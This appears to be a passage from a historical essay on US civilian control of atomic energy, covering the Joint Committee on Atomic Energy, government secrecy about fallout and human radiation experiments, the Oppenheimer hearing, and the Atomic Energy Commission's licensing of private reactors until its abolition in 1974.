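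Strauss, the Commission's chairman from 1953, resisted the committee more than most officials did. He was also Eisenhower's personal adviser on atomic energy, and he refused to give the committee some information, saying that disclosure would compromise his confidential advice to the president. Senator Clinton Anderson of New Mexico, who became the committee's chairman in 1955, was furious. Strauss turned down another term in 1958. Eisenhower then nominated him as secretary of commerce, and Anderson led the campaign that persuaded the Senate to reject him.

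The committee's senators agreed to confirm Lewis Strauss's successor, John McCone, only after he assured them that he shared their view of how to run the Commission. McCone later worked closely with them and sometimes sided with Congress against the budget policies of the president who had appointed him.

### The NATO inspection of 1960

The committee's best work as a watchdog concerned American weapons in Europe. By then the Commission had given up trying to assert civilian control over them. Its last concerted effort came in the spring of 1956, according to a history of custody attached to *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, which a White House aide sent to President Kennedy's national security adviser.

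The 1958 law allowed the United States to help Britain build its own nuclear weapons but not to transfer complete weapons to any ally. Executive branch witnesses had assured the committee that American forces would keep custody of complete weapons. The Department of Defense then devised a "two-key" system for the Thor and Jupiter missiles it was placing in Europe. The American warhead sat on a missile that the host country owned, and an American officer and a local officer each held one of the two keys needed to launch it. Ramey thought this gave the United States joint custody at most. He complained that the department did not officially tell the committee about the arrangement until the committee asked.

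He also described how secrecy helped officials manage the debate. The two-key system remained officially secret even after the government let reporters tour a Thor base in England and magazines printed photographs of the equipment. The committee's members could not discuss what they knew, while unnamed officials told newspapers that the custody law was out of date.

In early 1960 the committee objected to a plan to mount American nuclear weapons on British interceptors, which could take off with them during an alert. The department's lawyers argued that this would not count as a transfer and that, if it did, the president could order it as commander in chief. In a legal memorandum filed with Ramey's paper, the author replied that Congress had already decided how to help Britain, and that a president's authority is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. He conceded that the case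 was not "open and shut", but the committee's opposition stalled the plan.

That November and December, five members of the committee inspected more than fifteen nuclear sites in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. They took staff and consultants from the weapons laboratories, including the physicists Harold Agnew and John Foster. The group's chairman, Representative Chet Holifield of California, sent Kennedy its findings in a letter on 15 February 1961 (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1961). He called the custody of American weapons "fictional" and warned of accidents and unauthorised use. He also wrote that the Department of Defense had failed in its legal duty to give the committee adequate information on the arrangements.

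The inspectors worried that weapons could be seized too easily. They wanted at least two American guards with every weapon in transit, and they doubted that Jupiter missiles were safe in Italy and Turkey, where they feared political instability. They also recommended electronic locks, later known as permissive action links, which keep a weapon from working until someone enters the right code. The United States could keep the code somewhere else, so a rebel officer or foreign army that captured a weapon could not readily detonate it.

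Engineers at Sandia, a weapons laboratory in New Mexico, had been working on these locks at a low level before the committee became involved. According to an archival history reprinted in OpEdNews' *The U S Nuclear Presence*, an official named Stern also proposed mechanical and electronic "interlocks". His colleague Pender accepted that a lock would remove most of the reason for seizing a weapon, but objected that it could not stop anyone from seizing one and so might not satisfy the Joint Committee.

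The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) records Kennedy's decision on 6 June 1962 to buy locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those assigned to American forces. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy supported him, but at a later session with General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, members worried that the government might install the devices too soon.

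This is the clearest case in which the committee found a danger that the executive had tolerated and helped to correct it. The committee had the legal right to see the weapons, members willing to travel, and experts who could judge what they saw. But the correction strengthened the president's control over officers and allies and did not limit the president himself. He also kept the initiative. According to *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962), officials met the committee's senior members on 1 May 1962 to tell them that Kennedy had already decided to resume sending weapons to allied forces.

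### Watchdog or promoter?

On a favourable reading, no other congressional committee in modern times has had as much control over a secret programme. The executive's complaints support this. In 1953 or 1954, when Senator Mike Mansfield wanted to create a similar committee for intelligence, the CIA objected in *The Precedent of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* that the Joint Committee exercised a kind of control over the Atomic Energy Commission that belonged to the executive branch. The CIA also blamed the committee's members for press reports about the hydrogen bomb, and asked whether a joint intelligence committee would one day announce that the United States had an agent in Moscow.

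The committee could also make information public. In March 1959 Anderson released a Department of Defense report showing that radioactive fallout was reaching the ground much faster than the Commission had predicted. A commissioner had received a copy the previous December, but the department had tried to keep the report confidential.

Harold Green, a law professor who had worked for the Commission, and Alan Rosenthal, a political scientist, were more critical. The subtitle of *Government of the atom* (Green and Rosenthal, 1963), "the integration of powers", summed up their view. In a 1961 study, they had called the committee probably the most powerful in the nation's history. They found that it influenced policy more by joining the executive's discussions before decisions were made than by passing laws. The committee ignored budget ceilings when it wanted a project, and it substantially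 weakened executive privilege, the president's claim to keep internal advice from Congress.

Green and Rosenthal were most interested in the committee's "positive sense of mission". Its members wanted atomic energy to succeed and thought it was their job to see that it did. The two scholars believed that ordinary committees would almost certainly have spent substantially less on the programme and left the technology less advanced. On this account, the committee had taken over part of the executive's job, so it was badly placed to judge how well that job was done. Representative Craig Hosmer of California, a committee member, said in 1960 that he could not always tell whether a policy was for the committee or the Commission to decide.

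Power Magazine reports that the Commission, for its part, used the committee for protection against the White House. An agency with such an ally can avoid presidential control as well as outside criticism.

This arrangement left Congress as a whole less informed. The two chambers usually received a single finished bill, whereas two rival committees might have given them alternatives, and few members outside the Joint Committee knew enough to challenge it. Senator Stuart Symington of Missouri had served on the Armed Services Committee for eighteen years without learning how many atomic weapons the armed forces had or where they kept them. He found out only after joining the Joint Committee in 1971, and was shocked by how much influence Rickover had there. The committee's right to be "fully and currently informed" had given its 18 members a near monopoly on the information, and they had little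 reason to share it.

Both readings fit the record, because they concern different kinds of decision. The committee was an effective check when officials hid something from it, broke an assurance or moved more slowly than it wanted, but a poor one on whether the country needed another reactor or a larger stockpile, because its members usually wanted more of both. The NATO inspection is a partial exception, because the inspectors disliked NATO's growing reliance on nuclear weapons. Even then, Holifield told Kennedy that they did not want to ban battlefield nuclear weapons.

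The Joint Committee's legal powers do not fully explain how hard its members pushed the programme forward. The Congressional Research Service concludes that Congress had not set out to create one of its most powerful committees, and that personalities and circumstances mattered as much as the statute. Congress gave its two intelligence committees the same right to be "fully and currently informed" when it set them up in the 1970s, but in 2004 the 9/11 Commission still called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional". The commission suggested a joint committee on the atomic model as one remedy, which Congress did not adopt.

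### Why Congress abolished the committee

The committee lost its power once people outside the programme began asking whether nuclear energy was safe. In the early 1970s, as commercial reactors came into service, critics objected that the Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. The committee faced similar criticism because it had urged the Commission on. Some of its own members had begun to have doubts, others wanted it to cover energy in general, and it was no longer reliably united.

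The Commission was also becoming harder to control. In 1973 its new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, reorganised its staff without the committee's approval, although the committee had long expected to have the final say. Some members resented this, while others admired her. In 1974 Congress abolished the Commission, the single agency the Joint Committee had been built around. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and weapons.

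Other committees wanted the Joint Committee's jurisdiction. In October 1974 the House assigned its Interior Committee to review civilian nuclear programmes. Two years later Common Cause, a public advocacy group, called the Joint Committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". Holifield and several other longtime members had left Congress by then. In January 1977 the House's Democratic majority took away the Joint Committee's power over legislation, and on 5 August Congress formally abolished it.

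The committee had seemed permanent because few people in Congress cared about atomic energy or understood it. It could keep control of the subject only while that was true, and it lacked broad support when voters and other members became interested.

### Why a committee cannot have a veto now

A modern copy of the committee, for AI or any other technology, would also have less legal power. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a provision that let either chamber of Congress reverse the immigration service's decisions to suspend deportations. The House had used it against Jagdish Chadha, a foreign student who had overstayed his visa, through a resolution that neither the Senate nor the president had approved.

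The Court held by seven votes to two that the House could not do this. The resolution changed the legal rights and duties of people outside Congress, so it was legislation in substance. Under the Constitution, legislation must pass both the House and the Senate and then go to the president to be signed or vetoed. The House resolution had met neither requirement. A veto by one committee would violate them even more clearly, because a few members would be acting for all of Congress. Joint membership would not help, since nine senators and nine representatives cannot act for their full chambers.

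The concurrent resolution that Congress had relied on since 1958 for military agreements met the first requirement, passage by both chambers, but not the second, because it never went to the president. Justice Byron White warned in dissent that the ruling would deprive Congress of an important means of controlling the powers it had delegated. Congress could still refuse money or pass a new law, but the president could veto that law, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him.

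The decision did not affect the waiting periods, so Congress can still require an agency to show a committee its plans and wait 30 or 60 days before acting. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a committee could also direct an agency through the instructions that accompany spending bills, which agencies often follow because they will need money again the next year. In 1985 Congress rewrote its procedure for blocking nuclear cooperation agreements so that it requires a joint resolution, which goes to the president like a bill.

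## Did civilian control protect the public?

The Joint Committee had a legal right to know what the Commission was doing, but people who lived near the test sites did not and mostly had to rely on what the Commission told them. The Commission often misled them about fallout, the radioactive dust that settles after a nuclear explosion. It also kept experiments on hospital patients secret, partly because it feared being sued.

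### Downwind of the Nevada tests

In January 1951 the Commission began testing bombs in the Nevada desert, and by 1962 it had exploded about 100 in the open air. The wind carried much of the fallout over ranches and small towns in Nevada, Utah and Arizona. The Commission measured radiation there and repeatedly told residents they were in no danger, and a booklet it handed out in 1957 advised them not to worry.

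On 19 May 1953 heavy fallout reached St George, Utah, where officials asked people to stay indoors for a few hours. Ranchers in the region lost more than 4,000 sheep that spring, and the Commission announced that fallout had not killed them. The advocacy group Three Mile Island Alert (2024) cites the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *The forgotten guinea pigs* (1980) for its claim that the government then classified all evidence to the contrary. "All" may be too strong, but Sherman Christensen, the federal judge who had ruled against the ranchers in 1956, came to a similar view. In 1982 he concluded that the government had deceived his court, and he ordered a new trial, but an appeals court reversed him.

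People who sued over cancer also lost in the end. In 1984 another federal judge, Bruce Jenkins, found that the government had negligently failed to warn and monitor residents, and he ruled for the plaintiffs in ten of 24 test cases. The appeals court overturned his ruling in 1987 because federal law bars damages for decisions that involve policy judgement. The 1946 Act let courts review the Commission's decisions, but this did little to help people who learned decades later that the tests might have harmed them.

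Nobody knows how many people the fallout killed, because the cancers it causes can't be distinguished from other cancers. In 1997 the National Cancer Institute estimated that radioactive iodine from the Nevada tests would cause about 11,000 to 212,000 extra cases of thyroid cancer nationwide, a disease most people survive.

Congress eventually paid some of the people whose claims the courts had rejected. The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990 contained an apology and offered $50,000 to people who had lived in certain counties during the tests and later developed certain cancers. They did not have to prove that fallout had caused their illness, which would have been impossible. Congress let the programme lapse in June 2024. In July 2025 it revived the programme for a limited period, raised the payment to $100,000 and widened the area covered.

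### The Bravo test

On 1 March 1954 the United States set off a hydrogen bomb code-named Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, which it governed under a United Nations trusteeship. Planners expected a yield of six megatons, but the bomb produced 15, about 1,000 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). The bomb stood on a reef islet, so the explosion threw up millions of tons of radioactive coral and sand. Ash fell on Rongelap, 110 miles away, where 64 people received an estimated 175 rads, enough to cause radiation sickness. The authorities did not evacuate them for two days.

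On 11 March the Commission announced that, during "routine atomic tests", 28 Americans and 236 residents had gone to another island "according to plan as a precautionary measure". It said they had been unexpectedly exposed to some radioactivity, that there were no burns and that all were reported well. Calling the evacuation a precaution was misleading, since it began after the fallout had landed. The statement about burns may have been true that day, because radiation burns can take about two weeks to appear. Doctors later recorded extensive skin lesions among the people from Rongelap.

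Three days later a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, reached port with 23 contaminated men aboard, and the story could no longer be contained. On 31 March, Strauss told reporters that he was releasing only the parts of his report to Eisenhower that would not compromise national security (*Statement by Lewis L. Strauss*, 1954). He claimed that the boat had been inside the official danger area, but the National Security Archive points out that it had been 14 miles outside. The Navy had drawn the area to keep information from enemies, without considering health. The military soon made the area ten times larger.

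Secrecy also hindered treatment. American specialists refused, for security reasons, to tell Japanese doctors what was in the ash. Japan had no atomic secrecy rules, so the public there learned the composition of the fallout anyway. In May the Commission's medical staff reported that some of the crew might not recover. The Joint Committee was due to receive a copy of the report, with a request to keep it quiet because publicity would have "unfavorable repercussions". One of the men died in September, and the United States paid Japan $2 million the following January for the losses from Bravo and other tests.

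The Marshall Islanders had less influence than Japan. On 20 April their representatives petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests or, failing that, to require every possible precaution, safety instruction and compensation. The Commission and the State Department prepared a reply that called these suggestions "eminently reasonable" but defended the tests as serving peace and security. It also said there was no medical reason to expect permanent effects on the islanders' health. In December Strauss told the secretary of state that the exposed islanders had left "immediately". In 1955 officials postponed Rongelap's resettlement because the atoll was still unsafe. The United States paid the people exposed to Bravo nothing until the mid-1960s and did not set up a trust fund for another 24 years.

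Doctors treated the islanders but also studied them. The National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* (2024) describes a secret directive setting up Project 4.1, a study of how people respond to radiation from fallout. The yield suggests that the exposure was a blunder, as does a weapons designer's recollection, "We didn't know what the hell we were doing". But the secrecy made it easy to suspect that the government had exposed the islanders on purpose.

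### Experiments on people

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the atomic programme injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, mainly to learn how the body retains and excretes it. They wanted to protect plant workers and did not expect the injections to help the patients. Nearly all the injections took place under the Army, but the new civilian Commission had to decide what to do about them.

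In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, the Manhattan Project's former deputy medical director, recommended declassifying a report on two of the patients. The Commission overruled him within three months. *The AEC's Reaction*, a chapter from the 1995 report of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, quotes the Commission's declassification officer, who called the document "the most dangerous" because the experiments could lead to "a devastating lawsuit". The Commission's medical and public relations staff agreed that releasing the report would be unwise. Another 1947 memorandum, quoted in Deseret News' *Fear of suits bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994), set a general policy of classifying as secret documents about human experiments that might harm public opinion or "result in legal suits".

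Carroll Wilson, the Commission's general manager, also wrote two letters in 1947 setting rules for future experiments. Researchers needed a reasonable hope of helping the patient, and the second letter required "informed consent in writing". These rules were strict for the time, but the Commission hardly circulated them, even among its own researchers. It also used them to decide which old experiments it could declassify, and kept those that had broken the rules secret because they would look bad. The patients with the strongest grounds for complaint were therefore the least likely to find out. The main plutonium report, finished in 1950, did not become public until 1971.

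President Bill Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments in January 1994, after a newspaper investigation had identified some of the plutonium patients. None of its fourteen members were government officials, and Clinton ordered agencies to give it any document it wanted, including secret ones. According to the committee's *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report*, the federal government sponsored nearly 4,000 radiation experiments on people between 1944 and 1974. The Commission was one of several agencies involved.

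Most of the experiments used small amounts of radioactive tracers and probably hurt nobody. Some tracer studies raised children's risk of thyroid cancer by more than doctors would accept today, and several patients died soon after receiving much larger doses. The committee also found several hundred secret releases of radiation into the environment, usually to test weapons or equipment or to see how radiation spread. It thought the releases it could reconstruct were unlikely to have directly harmed the public.

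The uranium miners fared much worse. The government studied them while they dug ore for weapons and knew that radon in the mines was well above hazardous levels, but it neither required mine owners to provide ventilation nor adequately warned the men. At least several hundred died of lung cancer. Ventilation was a well-understood remedy, so this was probably the clearest case in which more openness would have saved lives.

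Some of the secrecy involved deception. The committee's *Conclusion* to its chapter on secrecy describes a cover story that officials used when collecting the bones of stillborn infants to measure fallout. It also describes how the Commission denied experimenting on people while its isotopes division was publicly advertising the results of such research. From 1951, presidential orders limited classification to national security, but officials could still informally ask people to keep unclassified matters from the press.

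The committee thought the distrust this created might be the greatest harm. The government acted on most of its recommendations. The Department of Energy's *Building Public Trust* reports that more than a million pages went to the National Archives and 300,000 went online. But after the attacks of September 2001, the government withdrew many of the records about experiments from public view.

### The Oppenheimer hearing

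Oppenheimer knew far more about the programme than the people living near its test sites. Nichols's charges against him covered his advice on the hydrogen bomb and his old links to communists. The most serious charge concerned Haakon Chevalier, a friend who had told him during the war about a way to pass technical information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused to take part and reported the approach months later, but he invented part of the story and at first withheld Chevalier's name.

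A three-member board chaired by Gordon Gray heard Oppenheimer's case from 12 April to 6 May 1954. It found him loyal and unusually discreet with secrets, but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The Atomic Energy Commission (1954) upheld that result on 29 June, with Strauss, Thomas Murray, Eugene Zuckert and Joseph Campbell voting against him. His consulting contract was due to expire the next day, so the Commission could have ended his access to secrets by not renewing it.

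In *Dissenting Opinion of Henry de Wolf Smyth*, Smyth (1954) argued that the only real question was whether Oppenheimer would reveal secrets. Investigators had watched him for much of eleven years, checking his mail and telephone calls, and found no sign that he had revealed any. Smyth called Oppenheimer's lies about Chevalier inexcusable but saw nothing like them in the years since. He wrote that the security system was "nothing to worship", because its only purpose, apart from preventing sabotage, was to protect secrets.

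The majority's best argument was that a senior man cannot be excused for lying to security officers when a junior one would be dismissed for it. They also maintained that Oppenheimer had "a just hearing", with what the Atomic Energy Commission recorded as four lawyers and the right to cross-examine every witness. But his lawyers had no clearance and had to leave the room during secret testimony, and the FBI had been passing Strauss reports of Oppenheimer's private conversations with them.

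Even Murray, who voted with the majority, wrote that sincere moral opposition to government policy "need not make a man a security risk". Many scientists doubted that the Commission would apply that principle. In a statement printed in Physics Today, the Council of the American Physical Society said it was "deeply perturbed" by the board's reasoning. According to the Federation of American Scientists, its University of Illinois chapter feared that physicists working for the government would soon face charges of having associated with Oppenheimer. Any advice that scientists chose to withhold is difficult to measure.

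On 16 December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the Commission's decision against him because the Commission had broken its own rules in reaching it.

### Who could criticise with knowledge

The rules on Restricted Data split the Commission's possible critics into two groups. People with clearances could see the evidence but had promised not to disclose it, and the Commission could revoke their clearances. Everyone else could speak freely but usually lacked the figures, and officials could dismiss them as uninformed. When the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1953, newspapers took it for a true hydrogen bomb, and scientists who knew it was a less advanced design could not correct them.

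The best outside criticism came from people who could collect evidence themselves. Japanese scientists had ash from the *Lucky Dragon*. Chemists anywhere could measure radioactive strontium in milk or bones, and the Commission could not keep them from getting samples. By 1957 the dispute was open enough for the Joint Committee to hold public hearings on fallout, where Commission and university scientists disagreed about whether any dose of radiation is safe. Outsiders could not examine patients' files or weapon designs in the same way.

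The Commission could sometimes silence even people who used no government papers. In 1950 it asked *Scientific American* not to publish an article by the physicist Hans Bethe on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine reluctantly cut the text and burned 3,000 copies it had already printed.

### The Progressive case

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine, refused a similar request. It had commissioned Howard Morland, a journalist without a security clearance, to write about secrecy in the weapons programme. Morland worked out the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb from published sources and interviews, and his editors sent a draft to the Department of Energy, which now held the Commission's secrets. The department replied that the article contained Restricted Data. It had already classified some questions about plutonium that Congressman Ronald Dellums had submitted on Morland's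 behalf.

The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which had kept the definition of Restricted Data and the power to seek court orders. In March 1979 Judge Robert Warren barred the magazine from publishing. American courts very rarely stop publication in advance, and eight years earlier the Supreme Court had refused to do so for the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren thought that wrongly allowing publication could be far more serious this time, because it might help other countries build hydrogen bombs.

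The court held some of its hearings in secret. Morland and the editors could not attend because they had refused security clearances, which would have restricted what they could write afterwards. Their lawyers accepted clearances but could not tell their clients what they had heard, so the defendants could not answer part of the case against them.

In September a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter by Charles Hansen, another private researcher, containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* printed Morland's article in November. The secrecy rule had let the government block the article for about six months, even though Morland had gathered the material himself. But the government could not stop a second person from doing the same work, and by suing, it had confirmed that Morland was broadly right. No higher court ruled on whether private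 work can be born secret, so the question is still open.

### Would the Army have done worse?

The threat from spies doesn't explain why the Commission hid patients' medical records from their families. The Commission did have secrets that a government should keep, such as weapon designs. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at wartime Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb and confessed in January 1950.

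The Atomic Energy Commission also released a great deal of information. The Army had begun declassifying documents in late 1945, when reviewers under the physicist Richard Tolman cleared about 500 in a few weeks. The Commission continued this work, and in 1955 it declassified much of its reactor research for an international conference in Geneva. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found that after about 1950 the government very rarely classified the existence of a human radiation experiment, and that its researchers had considerable success in keeping the risks of radioisotopes low.

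Military control would probably have protected the public no better and might well have been worse. The plutonium injections began under the Army. Joint Task Force Seven, a military body, ran the Bravo operation, and its headquarters wrote its own account of the decisions before the test, *BRAVO Shot, Operation CASTLE* (1954). The Joint Chiefs opposed any pause in testing after the accident. In 1953 the secretary of defense approved rules on consent for human experiments but kept the rules secret. In one case that points the other way, Friedell, an Army doctor, wanted to release the plutonium report and civilians stopped him.

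The civilians had much the same reasons for secrecy as the officers they replaced. They thought their programme was essential and worried that the public would turn against it. They could also classify the evidence, as the Chicago and Oak Ridge petitioners had feared.

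## What happened when private firms were let in?

Private organisations ran most of the government's atomic plants long before Congress let them own any. During the war Du Pont built and operated the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Union Carbide ran a uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, and the University of California managed Los Alamos. When the Commission took over in 1947, it inherited about 4,000 government employees and nearly 38,000 contractor employees. In 1954 Congress allowed companies to build and own reactors under licence, and made the Commission responsible for both promoting the new industry and keeping it safe.

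### Who owned, who operated and who paid

Under the government monopoly, the government owned the plant and its products, and a contractor supplied the managers, engineers and workers. The contractor usually received its costs plus a fixed fee, so a difficult job would not ruin it. The government also carried most of the risk of an accident. Du Pont, which critics had accused of profiteering in the First World War, took a fee of one dollar for Hanford but insisted that the government cover its losses and any claims against it.

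The contractors gained experience that was hard to get anywhere else. General Electric replaced Du Pont at Hanford in 1946, and in exchange the government agreed to provide an atomic laboratory near the company's headquarters in Schenectady, New York. Westinghouse built the reactor for the submarine *Nautilus*. By the 1960s these two companies were the leading sellers of commercial reactors.

Formally, the Commission had very strong control over its contractors, since it owned everything they used and could replace them. But it also wrote the safety rules for its own plants and judged whether its contractors had followed them. Congress kept this arrangement in 1954, when it created a licensing system but exempted plants that contractors ran for the Commission.

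### The Atomic Energy Act of 1954

Congress opened the field to private firms mainly for national prestige. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) reports that the country had no urgent need for more electricity, but officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop civilian nuclear power first. Commissioner Thomas Murray warned in 1953 that countries short of energy would drift towards the Soviet Union if it won the race.

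Eisenhower signed the Act on 30 August 1954. Companies could now own reactors and see much of the technical data that the government monopoly had kept from them. The government still owned the fuel and lent it to them, which gave the Commission a second means of control besides the licence. Congress gave this up in 1964, when it allowed private ownership of fuel, and it required power companies to own theirs by 1973.

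Congress copied the two-step licensing process from the law on broadcasting. A company needed a permit to build its reactor and then a licence to load fuel and operate it. For the permit, the Commission required only "reasonable assurance" that the company could build and run the plant without undue risk to the public, so engineers could settle some safety questions during construction. The early power reactors received a class of licence meant for research and development. For these, Congress instructed the Commission to regulate as little as public health and safety allowed.

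The Commission now had to make weapons, promote nuclear power and protect people from its dangers. It began the promotional work in January 1955, when it offered to do free research for companies in its national laboratories, subsidise some of their own research and waive the charge for fuel for seven years. Companies were still cautious, because nuclear electricity was bound to cost more than electricity from coal for years. By August, five companies or groups had announced plans, which pleased the Commission but not the Democrats on the Joint Committee. Two of those Democrats, Chet Holifield and Senator Albert Gore, proposed that the government build six pilot plants itself, and Congress narrowly defeated their bill.

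The Commission therefore needed private reactors to show that its policy was working. Commissioner Willard Libby feared that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". His colleagues knew that a bad accident could also destroy the industry, but an accident was only hypothetical and they were already under pressure from Congress.

### The Fermi reactor

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison, applied to build a reactor on the shore of Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. It would be a fast breeder, designed to make more fissionable material than it used. Engineers knew much less about fast breeders than about water-cooled reactors. The company later named the reactor after Enrico Fermi.

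The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts, reviewed the application. It told the Commission privately that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run at that site "without public hazard". It also doubted that the company could answer the committee's questions in time, and urged the Commission to do more experiments on breeder reactors.

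The public learned of these doubts through a budget hearing. In June a congressman taunted Strauss, the Commission's chairman, by saying that the company did not intend to build anything. Strauss replied that he had been invited to the groundbreaking on 8 August and planned to attend, although the Commission had not yet decided whether to grant the permit. The next day Murray, who was worried about safety, disclosed the advisers' conclusions.

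The Joint Committee was furious that the Commission had not told it about the safety report, and asked for a copy. The Commission offered one only if the committee would keep it "administratively confidential", and the committee refused. The Commission also refused to give the report to the governor of Michigan, G. Mennen Williams, because it was an internal document. The people living nearest the reactor therefore had less access to the safety advice than the company's regulators, who wanted the project to succeed.

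On 2 August the commissioners granted the permit by three votes to one, with Murray dissenting. Their staff were more optimistic than the advisers because the company had promised to carry out tests. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the Commission would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied about safety, but said that waiting might delay a very important programme. The Commission added the word "conditional" to the permit to show that the company still had to resolve the doubts before it could operate.

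Several unions challenged the permit, arguing that the reactor would endanger their members. After formal hearings the Commission confirmed its decision in 1959, but a federal appeals court set the permit aside, according to *Atomic Energy Law*, a case note in the Michigan Law Review. The permit allowed the company to build the reactor but not to operate it, according to the summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961). The Court upheld the permit by seven votes to two on 12 June 1961. The Commission could leave its final safety finding until the company applied for an operating licence, and the company was building at its own risk.

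Justice William Douglas dissented, joined by Justice Hugo Black. He doubted that a regulator would refuse a licence after a company had spent millions of dollars on a finished plant. The majority's reading was better, because the law plainly provided for two steps. But Douglas understood the practical problem, particularly for a regulator that was also responsible for the industry's growth.

The reactor began operating in 1963. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted. Little radioactivity escaped and nobody was hurt, so the worst fears about the site did not come true, but the accident suggested that the advisers had been right to want more experiments first. The reactor closed for good in 1972.

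### Insurance against a disaster

Senator Anderson, the Joint Committee's chairman, responded to the Fermi dispute by proposing that Congress give the safety advisers a permanent place in the law, make their reports on licences public and require a public hearing on every reactor application. The Commission opposed all three reforms but gave way because Anderson attached them to a bill that it and the industry badly wanted. The bill became the Price–Anderson Act in August 1957.

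The bill was about who would pay for a catastrophe. Private insurers offered up to $60 million of cover per reactor, far more than any other industry could get, but companies feared that a severe accident would cost much more. Francis McCune of General Electric told the Joint Committee that his company would stop work on the Dresden power station in Illinois if Congress did not act. The chairman of Consolidated Edison said the company would finish its plant at Indian Point, near New York City, but would not load the fuel.

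WASH-740, a study by Brookhaven National Laboratory for the Commission published in March 1957, gave them good reason to worry. In its worst case, an accident at a large reactor about 30 miles from a city would kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of property damage. The experts thought such an accident extremely unlikely, but they had almost no operating experience to base an estimate on.

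Under the Act, the government would pay up to $500 million on top of the private insurance, and nobody would be liable for damages above the combined $560 million. That total was 8 per cent of the property damage in the study's worst case. Walker and Wellock describe Anderson's choice of $500 million as rather arbitrary. He wanted to avoid giving the industry a blank cheque. Congress could vote more money after an accident but did not have to.

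The Act gave some protection to potential victims, who might otherwise have won a lawsuit against a bankrupt utility and received very little. But it also moved much of the risk from the companies to the public and weakened one of the usual reasons for companies to be careful. Walker and Wellock conclude that the Act was meant largely to promote nuclear power. Congress has since replaced most of the government's share with payments that reactor owners must make after an accident, and the total cover is now about $16 billion.

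### The tests that failed

Orders for reactors were slow until General Electric and Westinghouse began offering complete plants at a fixed price. The two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars on these deals but created a market. Utilities bought 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Between 1965 and 1970 the Commission's regulatory staff grew by about half, while its caseload grew by about 600 per cent. Many of the new plants were to produce 800 to 1,100 megawatts, although nobody had yet operated a plant much larger than 200 megawatts.

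As reactors grew larger, experts could no longer assume that the containment building, the thick shell around each reactor, would hold the radioactivity even if the fuel melted. In a very large reactor, the molten fuel might produce enough heat to break through. At the urging of the safety advisers, the Commission set up a task force, which confirmed in 1967 that the building might fail. Public safety therefore depended on the emergency cooling system, which had to flood the core with water if a pipe broke.

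Engineers had hardly tested these systems. The Commission was planning a test reactor in Idaho, but the project was badly managed and always late. The Commission also diverted money from it to the fast breeder programme. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers ran small preliminary experiments with an electrically heated model core nine inches long. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90 per cent of it ran out through the break without reaching the core.

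The tests showed that the engineers' methods of predicting what would happen were unreliable, but did not prove that the cooling systems would fail, because the model was very different from a real reactor. The Commission tried to keep the results quiet, even from the Joint Committee, while it looked for a solution. In June 1971 it published interim rules that forced some plants to run at lower temperatures. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded two years earlier, called the rules vague, and some scientists in the Commission's own laboratories shared its doubts. Public hearings on the subject, which took 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages, exposed the disagreements among the Commission's experts.

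### Calvert Cliffs and the end of the Commission

The Commission was also losing the trust of environmentalists. For years it had refused to regulate the hot water that nuclear plants discharged into rivers and lakes, arguing that the law covered only radiation. Courts agreed, but it looked like an excuse. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at a laboratory the Commission funded, claimed that the Commission's radiation limits could allow thousands of extra cancers a year. Most specialists thought they had greatly exaggerated the danger, and most plants released less than 3 per cent of what the limits allowed. The Commission nevertheless proposed design targets about 100 times stricter than the limits, which annoyed the industry and failed to win over the critics.

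From January 1970 the National Environmental Policy Act required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. The Commission did as little as it thought it could, relying on other agencies' assessments and letting its licensing boards consider environmental questions only if someone raised them. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant in Maryland sued, and on 23 July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the Commission's "crabbed interpretation" made a mockery of the law.

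James Schlesinger, who became chairman that summer, persuaded his colleagues not to appeal. In October he told an industry audience not to expect the Commission to fight its "political, social, and commercial battles", and said the agency should act as a referee. The change came too late, and the Commission was soon embarrassed again when Kansas scientists showed that a salt mine it had chosen for nuclear waste was unsuitable.

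Congress abolished the Commission in 1974 and gave licensing and safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975. The development work went to a separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. Critics had long wanted to separate regulation from promotion, but Nixon proposed the split because he hoped, after the Arab oil embargo, that a specialised agency would license plants faster.

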